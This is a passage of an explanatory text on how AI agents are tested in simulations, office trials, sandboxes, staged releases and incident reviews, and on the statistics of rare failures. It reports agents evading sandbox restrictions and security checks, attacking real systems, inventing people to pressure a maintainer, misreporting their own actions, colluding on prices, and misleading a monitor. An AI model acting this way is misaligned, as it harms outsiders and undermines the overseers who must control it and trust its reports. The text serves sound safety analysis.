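where $b$ is the usual number sold, $p$ the price, $p_0$ a reference price and $e$ the price elasticity, a negative number. The multiplier $m$ covers the weather, the day, the season and the variety of products on offer. If a drink usually sells 10 cans a day at $2 and has an elasticity of −1.5, raising the price to $2.50 cuts sales to about 6.

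Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock. A person who tried the task once, for five hours, finished with $844. But models often treated an order as delivered on the morning of its expected arrival, tried to restock before the goods had come, and got an error. Waiting a few hours would have fixed this. In its worst run, Sonnet sold nothing and declared the business closed instead of waiting. When the $2 fee continued, it reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime.

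Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the real shop, a small fridge with some baskets in the company's San Francisco office. The customers were Anthropic employees, who could message the agent. In the first phase, in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 lost money. According to Anthropic, employees talked it into discount codes and free goods, and it sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. For a time it also told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

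In the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs used newer models, showed the agent what it had paid for each item, and told it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Adding a second agent as chief executive was less successful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but this agent tripled the number of refunds and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

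The improvement is hard to attribute to any one change, because several happened at once and employees were also tiring of haggling. They moved on to other tricks. One proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, and both agents were ready to sign until a colleague mentioned that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Another convinced the shopkeeper that a staff member had been elected its chief executive.

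### Which failures the simulation could have shown

By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven real machines, mostly in the offices of AI companies, with more than 500 users. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes enough incidents to compare with the simulated ones.

| Failure | Simulation | Real machines |
|---|---|---|
| Escalating wildly over a minor obstacle | Yes | Yes |
| Acting on false beliefs about the business | Yes | Yes |
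| Giving in to customers who ask for bargains | Impossible in the original version | Yes |
| Believing an impostor | No customers to impersonate anyone | Yes |
| Fixing prices with rival agents | Yes, in a later version | No rival agents in the shop |

The first row is the strongest evidence for the simulation. When Andon Labs' staff took more than half an hour to handle some refunds, the chief-executive agent at one real site filled its notes with talk of a nuclear payment apocalypse. This closely resembles the simulated agent's call to the FBI, since both agents needed only to wait. Someone who had read the simulated transcripts could have anticipated this kind of reaction.

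The simulation did not reveal the most common commercial failure, agents being talked into discounts, because it represented customers with a formula that did not include haggling. A real customer persuaded one agent to sell $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. Another person copied an Andon Labs employee's profile on Slack, the messaging service, and got an agent to agree to sell MacBooks for $5 each. The agent could see only display names, so it could not tell the two accounts apart. The order did not go through because a person had to approve purchases.

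Testers can look for such gaps before a trial by listing everyone who will deal with the agent once it is deployed and checking who plays each of them in the simulation. Andon Labs has since used its experience with real machines to improve the simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries among the additions.

The last row of the table shows that trials have gaps too. In a simulation with competing vending machines, the models could email each other. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, while Claude Opus 5 made the most money. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements. A trial in an office with one shop can't show whether an agent would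 do this in a real market.

It is also unclear how much of the cheating happens because the setting is simulated. In *Vending-Bench*, a talk about the company's later work, Petersson (2026) describes how Claude Fable 5 considered withholding a refund for a faulty item because the customer wasn't real.

Whereas the bank's employees were unusually careful, Andon Labs says that people at most sites with real machines tried to trick the agents several times a day. The company acknowledges that this made the trials somewhat less realistic. It learned quickly what could go wrong, but an ordinary office would probably see these failures less often.

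None of this measures how well a model's simulated profit predicts its real profit. Sonnet 3.5 did well in the first simulation and Sonnet 3.7 did badly in the first shop, but both the models and their tools were different. A proper test would run several models in both settings with the same tools and compare the rankings.

### Repeating a real incident

Even a long trial may produce only one example of each failure. Andon Labs had Google's Gemini run a café in Stockholm. In a few months, it lost 6,000 (Petersson doesn't name the currency) and agreed to a 99% discount for a customer who asked. The company replaced it with GPT, which seemed to do better. But Gemini had managed the café during its launch, when newspaper stories brought in unusual customers, so the figures don't show which model is the better manager.

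Andon Labs copies a real business at a chosen moment, including the agent's whole history, and lets the copy continue in simulation. At one of the company's radio stations, a listener asked Gemini for a song strongly associated with Nazi marches, and Gemini played it. Petersson and his colleagues then gave the same request to four models, 25 times each, in a copy of the station. Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time, Gemini played it about half the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never played it.

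Zero in 25 attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 13%, by the Wilson interval used earlier for hacking tests. Still, the repeats make it possible to compare models, which a single incident does not. They resemble the replayed ChatGPT conversations, except that here the simulation can continue for many turns. Petersson says models can't recognise the copy during the first few turns, since everything they remember really happened. After that, the customers are simulated again, with the usual problems. The method also needs a real incident to start from, so it can measure a known failure but won't predict a new one.

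### Regulatory sandboxes

Trials like these are private arrangements, whereas a regulator supervises those in a regulatory sandbox. Article 57 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires every member state to have at least one such sandbox. The developer and a national authority agree on a written plan to develop and test a system for a limited time before its release. The authority can suspend the trial if it finds a serious risk that nobody can mitigate. A developer who follows the plan in good faith escapes administrative fines but remains liable for harm to others. At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the activities and their results, which the developer can use as evidence that the system complies with the law.

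The original deadline for setting up sandboxes was 2 August 2026. A year earlier, only Spain had a working sandbox and sixteen countries had announced no plans for one, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026), which cites the European Parliament's research service. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then amended the Act. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the deadline is now 2 August 2027 and that the EU's AI Office may also set up its own sandbox.

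Spain's sandbox has hosted 12 high-risk systems, the Act's term for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. The scheme can therefore operate, but one can't tell from that number which failures the trials exposed or whether the systems later behaved as expected. Such evidence is hard to obtain because, under Article 57, an exit report becomes public only if both the developer and the authority agree. A developer whose trial went badly has little reason to agree, so the published reports may overrepresent successful trials.

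The UK medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs the AI Airlock, a scheme for medical software. Its pilot, which ended in spring 2025, took five products, including a Philips tool that drafts the summary of a radiology report, a system that predicts which patients with chronic lung disease will deteriorate, and software that watches for declining performance in a hospital's other AI products. The pilot mainly examined what evidence a manufacturer should provide, for example on how to detect invented statements or show a doctor the reasons for a prediction. This helps a regulator write guidance, but it doesn't forecast how often the radiology tool will leave out a tumour. Testing such a forecast would require following the tool into hospitals and counting its errors.

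Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and the country's media and technology regulator ran the Global AI Assurance Pilot in 2025, pairing 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The firms tested real applications in settings such as hospitals and banks. The foundation reported that ready-made test data seldom suited the application, so the testers had to create their own. It also found that examining only the final answer could hide the step where an error arose, and that language models were useful as graders but people had to check them.

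These lessons concern weaknesses in the tests as much as failures in the products. The organisers could learn more about how well the tests predict errors by asking the 17 organisations a year later which errors users had reported and whether the testers had already found them. Some applications will have changed by then, so each organisation would also need to record which version the testers saw.

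There is little published evidence that regulatory sandboxes predict performance in use. Researchers have measured other effects. Cornelli and colleagues (2020) found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering the UK's sandbox for financial technology. Investors may have seen admission as a mark of quality, but the result doesn't show whether the products were safer. To show that, an authority would have to publish the failures and rates it expected before each trial, the number of users and how it chose them, and the same counts after release, including for products that left the sandbox early.

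### Widening a release in stages

A staged release is a sequence of trials, each of which admits more people or allows the system to do more. The developer decides beforehand which results would stop the expansion. Suppose the bank's agent sends 5 cards to strangers per 100,000 conversations, though nobody knows this yet. The bank will pause the agent as soon as it learns of one misdirected card.

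| Stage | Conversations | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited customers | 1,000 | 0.05 | 5% |
| One region | 20,000 | 1 | 63% |
| All customers, first month | 500,000 | 25 | Almost 100% |

The agent will probably get through the first stage without a failure. It has about a 35% chance of getting through both early stages without one and reaching all customers. Even then, if the bank finds out about the errors quickly, the rule should stop the agent long before it has misdirected 25 cards.

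If customers typically take ten days to notice that a card is missing, a one-week second stage will end before most complaints arrive. After the full release, the agent will handle about 167,000 conversations in ten days, so roughly eight more cards will go to strangers while the bank waits for the first complaint. Each stage should therefore last longer than it takes to discover a serious failure.

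OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages in September 2026, limiting both who had access and which abilities they could use. In August the company had said it could not rule out that the model would reach the "Critical" level for hacking, the highest in its safety framework. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached that level. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities.

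Two days later, OpenAI began giving a limited set of organisations access to the model. It announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that paying ChatGPT users and software developers would follow "over the coming days". The general-use version refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI planned to use a programme called Daybreak to admit more users and gradually loosen the restrictions on security work.

A gap of a few days is long enough to find an overloaded server or a filter that blocks harmless questions, but probably too short to find successful misuse, since a company may not discover for weeks that somebody has broken into its network.

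Besides the difference in size, approved security testers have the stronger version and mostly good intentions, while the public has the restricted version and includes people who will try to get around the filters. If the testers cause no harm, OpenAI learns little about what a criminal could do with the same abilities, or about how well the filters will resist thousands of people attacking them at once. Neither group tests the filters safely, so OpenAI would have to hire people to attack them before widening access.

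OpenAI could make the rollout useful as evidence by publishing, for each stage, how often it expected users to defeat the filters, how often it expected Astra to act outside its instructions, and what rates would make it stop the rollout. Outsiders could then compare those figures with the counts from live use. Without the published figures, a stage with no reported problems might mean that the model is safe, that its users were careful, or that nobody has noticed the damage yet.

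## Incidents that testing missed, caught or caused

After an AI system fails, investigators can ask whether anyone had identified the risk beforehand, whether anyone tested for it, whether the test revealed it, and whether anyone acted on the result. Each gap needs a different fix. A developer who never thought of the failure needs a better list of things to test, while one who saw a warning and released the product anyway needs to change how it makes decisions.

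### The flattering version of ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI noticed the problem over the weekend and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

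A second post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks before release. Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. The safety tests that could stop a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some staff who had spent time talking to the model felt that its behaviour was slightly off, which was the only warning.

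OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the company had not tested for it. Researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but none of that work had become part of the release process. OpenAI released the model because its metrics were good, even though a few people were uneasy about it. The company has since called this the wrong decision.

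A larger user trial would probably not have helped. The trial measured approval through thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and flattery can win approval. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update, and it believes this helped weaken the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. If so, the same kind of data helped cause the problem and then made the trial results look good. A bank that judged its card agent by customer satisfaction would make a similar mistake, because fraudsters who received other people's cards would also be satisfied.

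OpenAI had also tested many of the changes in the update separately, and each had looked beneficial. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes may have caused the problem when combined.

"Slightly off" was a vague warning from OpenAI's expert testers, and OpenAI doesn't say how often testers feel that way about updates that turn out fine, so the right response was less obvious at the time than it seems in hindsight. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behaviour problem, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the bad updates and 30% of the good ones. Their unease then raises the probability of a problem from 10% to about 23%. That might not be enough to cancel the update, but it would justify spending a few days finding out what bothered them.

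OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat problems with deception or personality as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the user trial results look good.

### A model that kept trying

In 2026, OpenAI's tests missed another set of failures, this time in a model that only a limited group inside the company was using. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI paused access after the failures appeared in internal use.

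In one case, the model had instructions to post its results on a public programming challenge only to Slack. The challenge's rules called for posting them publicly on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent about an hour getting past restrictions that should have kept it from posting outside. Earlier models had given up at this point. The consequences were mild but irreversible. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later record-breaking entries used it.

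In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check blocked it, the model worked around the check and openly said it was doing so.

The general risk was known by March 2026, when AISI published a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of sandboxes. OpenAI's tests were designed for models that worked on shorter tasks, so they were too short to show what a model does after being stuck for an hour. Many of the existing safeguards also judged one action at a time, so they could miss an unacceptable sequence if each step looked acceptable.

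Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview before wider internal use, but the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

OpenAI turned its incidents into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. It then replayed some situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. That judgement seems generous in one case, where the model issued a command to stop every program it had permission to stop on a machine, although the command timed out before taking effect.

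By 20 July, several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the new safeguards. The replays are good evidence that OpenAI fixed known weaknesses, but they can't show how the model would behave in new situations.

### A release that OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in some internal tests the model gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points. The model had also done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. Press reports did not identify these evaluations, according to the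 Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

OpenAI had named these failures, tested for them, found them and acted. The decision also came at a bad time for OpenAI, a day before its annual developer conference. That makes it believable that OpenAI trusted its tests, but doesn't show whether the tests were right.

Nobody can know what would have happened if OpenAI had released the model. It might have deleted customers' files and lied about it. Filters and monitors in the finished product might have stopped nearly all such behaviour, or the tests might have exaggerated it. OpenAI could estimate the model's live failure rate by multiplying the previous model's rate by the change it saw in tests, as in the earlier harassment example, but it could check the estimate only by releasing the model.

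The benefits that users lost are equally uncertain. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was better at finishing complex tasks and less likely to stop early. That persistence may also have made it worse at respecting limits, and Jain said finding the right balance remains difficult.

A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on public sale in mid-November, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Its record with customers won't settle the question either, because OpenAI had kept developing it in the meantime.

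### Tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, models attacked real targets during hacking tests. The models were supposed to have internet access in some of these tests but not in others.

| Test | Intended internet access | How models came to act on real systems |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal evaluation | None | They escaped the test environment |
| Exercises by an outside partner for Anthropic and OpenAI | None | A setup error left a connection open |
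| AISI's network simulation | Yes | They used permitted access for unauthorised actions |

In the first case, OpenAI's agents compromised outside accounts and then got into Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) reports that the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. OpenAI had apparently already seen its long-running model get past sandbox restrictions, so it had a specific warning that isolation could fail. The safeguards it had added for that model didn't prevent the attack.

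Anthropic found its incidents in old records. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and announced three incidents on 30 July. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth incident, from January, while collecting records for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This second search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

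Using Claude to review Claude carries some risk. When Anthropic tried one of its newer monitors on the worst incident, the reviewed model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. However, the large search did find that incident, which is somewhat reassuring.

All four incidents occurred in exercises built by the same partner. According to the instructions, Claude had no internet access. Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then got into a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the exercise covered it, and downloaded user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped when it realised they were real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in that transcript,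 it usually carried on, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

Anthropic's first explanation was that Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation. By September, the company thought this explanation relied too heavily on Claude's own statements. It now believes that the models tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue and were reckless in pursuing the task. It had reported milder forms of both faults in earlier models, but it did not anticipate how severe they could be because it had never tested models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution.

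The testing company Irregular says one of its customers first disclosed the problem on 30 July, the date of Anthropic's announcement. Irregular explains in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it had checked the fictional name but overlooked a little-known real website. OpenAI (2026) reported that one of its models had also attacked a real site in Irregular's tests.

AISI's case was different because it had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models between 25 and 28 July. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has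 found no resulting harm.

Some runs had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed for the intended solution. AISI had listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack but hadn't explained what they were allowed to do on the internet.

AISI also had a warning. On 21 July, four days before the first of these runs, it had reported cheating in all of its hacking tests. It had accepted the risk of giving earlier models internet access, and it admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Like the officials who left the findings of disaster exercises unused, AISI knew about a weakness but hadn't yet changed its plans. Its general security monitoring eventually detected the problem, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

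### Realism and containment

Irregular says it sometimes allows controlled internet access in tests because real attackers use the internet, so a test without it can underestimate what they could do with the model. A realistic test also gives the model fewer cues that nothing is at stake, but it can cause actual harm if the targets are real.

A low risk per run adds up over many runs. Irregular says incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. It typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. If the rate were 1 in 20,000 and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one incident would be about 39% in 10,000 runs and over 99% in 100,000.

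These incidents are also hard to find, because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks the model is allowed to make. If a monitor caught every real incident but flagged 1% of ordinary runs, staff would have to review about 200 harmless runs for each real incident.

Evaluators can avoid much of the danger by using a closed simulation, as AISI did when it studied unsanctioned attacks after July, but they learn less. Anthropic rebuilt parts of the incidents in simulation. In its version of the hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about drawing conclusions about real systems from the 30% figure.

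Some of the danger in July came from access that made the tests no more realistic. AISI's agents needed to download tools, but that didn't require being able to message strangers. AISI was already using finer network controls in all its other evaluations. The bank could similarly connect its agent to the real card system, to see how it handles delays, but send every card to the bank's own post room. The bank would learn almost as much, and no stranger would get a card.

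Even after removing the unnecessary access, evaluators still have to give up some safety or some realism. To find out whether an agent would deceive a real software maintainer, they would have to let it contact one who didn't know about the test. Hiring an actor is safer, but the agent may notice that the exchange is staged.

### What evaluators changed

Most of the changes since July limit what a model can reach or make it easier to stop. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests for several weeks and resumed them by 31 August. Dey's *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* reports that outside testers working with reduced safeguards must now isolate the models from the internet by default, check the setup before starting and watch the models throughout. Anthropic also built an automatic monitor that looks for attempts to escape a test or unexpected internet access. When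 it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*.

OpenAI strengthened isolation and tightened network restrictions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company kept many training and testing jobs paused until it could move them to safer environments. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also introduced an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before anyone uses it internally. This addresses a gap in the usual release tests, which offer no protection before public release, when the incidents happened.

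Irregular now plans to check its fictional names before every run, since someone can register a matching website at any time. It is also expanding human review of what models do during tests.

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and promised tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests. It had made these changes by 1 October and could resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) on 1 December, but the setup error in the Zero Energy network shows that the additional checks did not catch everything.

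Other evaluators have looked through their own records. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts by August. METR (2026) said an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders, and promised a fuller update. Anthropic has given METR access to staff and transcripts for an independent investigation lasting at least eight weeks.

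There is less evidence about how well the new controls work. Anthropic found that its live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its incidents. In a harder test, people who know nothing about the monitors would invent new ways for an agent to misbehave, and testers would count how many the monitors stop.

### Why incident lists cannot give failure rates

It is tempting to add up these cases and conclude that testing fails often, or that one developer's models are more dangerous than another's. But the number of known incidents depends on more than the failure rate. If people use a system $N$ times, it fails with probability $p$ each time, and someone notices and reports a failure with probability $d$, the expected number of reports is

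$$I=N\,p\,d$$

Suppose the bank receives 12 reports of misdirected cards one year and 24 the next. If the agent handled three times as many conversations in the second year and customers were equally likely to report a failure, the failure rate fell by a third. If the number of conversations stayed the same but customers became twice as likely to report a failure because the bank made complaining easier, the failure rate didn't change.

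Incident lists usually contain only $I$, and they can mislead even about that because people count incidents differently. The AI Incident Database records all 19 unsanctioned actions in AISI's test as a single entry, *Incident 1633*. Anthropic counts four runs in which Opus 4.7 attacked the same target as one incident. Irregular says that several companies' disclosures concern one underlying problem in its environment, so anyone counting announcements will count that problem more than once.

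Anthropic's search shows how much the choice of $N$ matters. The first three incidents involved six runs, or about 4 per 100,000 when divided by the 141,000 transcripts in the first scan. The fourth incident brings the total to seven runs, or about 0.0015 per 100,000 when divided by the 481 million transcripts in the larger search, which is nearly 3,000 times lower. Neither figure is the rate at which Claude attacks outsiders when it has the chance, because Claude had no such chance in most of the 481 million transcripts, and Anthropic believed only that it might have had one in the 141,000.

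The chance that an incident is discovered also varies. Nobody noticed Anthropic's January incident until August. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google and Moonshot AI among the companies that have disclosed unwanted behaviour by agents. A company missing from that list may have safer models, or it may have missed incidents because it didn't run a search as large as the one that covered 481 million transcripts.

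AISI's figures are better because it knows how many runs there were. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). But the runs influenced one another. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. In Sol's one run with unsanctioned actions, the agent also used something that another developer's agent had left in public. So the usual confidence intervals would be too narrow, as with Astra's simulated attacks.

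Replaying an incident a controlled number of times measures how often a model behaves the same way in that one situation. In October, Anthropic restarted AISI's worst case from a point before the attack. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. This is strong evidence that the models differ in that situation, but a list of incidents can't show how often customers' agents get into it.

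## What can be said about rare and severe failures

Some failures are so rare that there may be no incidents to count. Tail risk is the risk from events that are very unlikely on any one occasion but very harmful when they occur. For the bank, such an event might be a conversation in which the agent gives a thief control of an account. If this happened once in ten million conversations, the testers would probably never see it.

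### What a clean test proves

Suppose the testers run $n$ independent conversations and none of them fails. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of $p$ at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, a bank that tests an agent in 3,000 conversations and sees no failures can say with 95% confidence that the agent fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test alone doesn't support a stronger claim.

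A million replies without a failure give an upper bound of three failures per million. For a chatbot that sends a billion replies a day, that bound allows up to 3,000 failures a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that, at scale, events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent in use.

The same reasoning shows how likely a test is to reveal a failure whose rate we know. A one-in-ten-million failure appears at least once in a million samples with probability

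$$1-(1-10^{-7})^{10^6}\approx 9.5\%$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing it, testers would need about 30 million samples.

Deployment Simulation replays old ChatGPT conversations with a new model. OpenAI says its experiments with this method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that threshold would occur nearly 5,000 times daily. Williams and colleagues set a higher threshold, about 3 in 100,000, for noticing new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's live traffic.

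Measuring how often a behaviour occurs takes more data than detecting it. A million replies would contain about five cases of a behaviour that occurs once in 200,000 replies. If testers found exactly five, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 1.6 to 11.7 per million, a sevenfold range.

These calculations also assume that the grader recognises every failure. If it catches only a fraction $d$ of them, the upper bound becomes $3/(nd)$. If it can't recognise a particular kind of failure, the tests provide no upper bound on how often that kind occurs.

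### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. A system that just met this limit would run for about ten billion hours, on average, before it failed. Observing one failure would take about 1.14 million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel. A single failure would give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

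Fixing each bug as it is found and extrapolating the improvement can still require impractically long testing. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the target, and the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years to appear.

They also note an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that engineers can test much faster than real time. The bank's agent is closer to this case than a flight computer is. If it handles six million conversations a year, the bank could conceivably simulate that many before release. A test with no failures would put the upper bound at three failures a year, provided the simulated conversations resemble the real ones. That rate may be acceptable for misdirected cards, but not if a single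 failure could empty every account.

Driverless cars are harder to test because test miles have to be driven in real time. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, that demonstrating their reliability would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions. American drivers then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night, averaging 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years to do this. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries.

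Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if all we know about a system is that it has run for $t$ hours without failing, we should give it only about an even chance of running for another $t$ hours without failing. A claim that it will run for a million hours therefore requires about a million hours of failure-free operation, or some other reason to trust it.

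Engineers usually have reasons for confidence besides test driving. A researcher who revisited the RAND calculation argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, that nobody would build a vehicle without precautions that justify some confidence before it drives. The question is then how much confidence the driving adds. The researcher also warns that strong claims remain hard to prove and depend heavily on how much confidence was justified before the driving began.

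When failures are very rare, the design of the software can matter more than the test. Suppose two teams consider whether the bank's agent has a fault that makes it fail once in a million conversations. The first team has built software that blocks any card order before an identity check, so it puts the chance of such a fault at 10%. The second has only written instructions for the model and puts the chance at 90%. Both then run a million conversations without a failure, which would happen 37% of the time if the fault existed. The first team's estimate falls to about 4%, while the second's falls only to 77%.

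### Forecasting from near misses

Testers can get more information by counting something more common than the disaster. Replying to the RAND figures, Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, since seat belts and airbags will protect people in driverless cars too. He estimated that a million miles would be enough to show with 95% confidence that such cars crash no more often than human drivers. A hundred cars could cover that distance in a year. But crash counts are good evidence about deaths only if driverless crashes are as dangerous as those involving human drivers. If driverless cars crashed half as often, but each crash was three times as likely to kill someone, deaths would rise by 50%.

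Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied a related idea to language models. A model can reply differently each time it receives the same query, so even a query that it almost always refuses may have a small probability $p$ of getting a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call $p$ the query's elicitation probability. A tester who collects only one reply per query learns whether that reply was harmful. Estimating $p$ also shows how likely a query that passed is to get a harmful answer if it is sent again.

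They convert each probability into a score,

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

using natural logarithms. The score rises with $p$ but has no upper limit, so a straight line fitted to scores can never predict a probability above 100%. They then take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high:

$$\log\frac{1}{n}=a\psi+b$$

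Here $1/n$ is that share and $a$ is negative, because higher scores are rarer. Solving for the score that one query in $n$ should reach gives

$$\psi(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}$$

(The paper prints this last step with the opposite sign on $b$.) The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three standard forms as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume these scores follow one of them, the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail gives a straight line on this plot.

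In a simplified example with two points instead of ten, the worst query in 100 has a 0.01% chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1% chance.

| Number of queries | $-\log p$ for the worst query | Score | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4.61 | −1.53 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.30 | −0.83 | 10% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.15 | −0.14 | 32% |

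Each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.69 to the score, which halves $-\log p$. A tester who collected one reply to each of the first 1,000 queries might well have seen no failures, but the forecast is that 100,000 queries will probably include one that produces a failure about a third of the time.

Risk can also add up across many queries, even when no single query is likely to get a harmful answer. If each of 100,000 queries had a 1-in-100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk as well as the risk from the worst query.

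### How accurate the forecasts were

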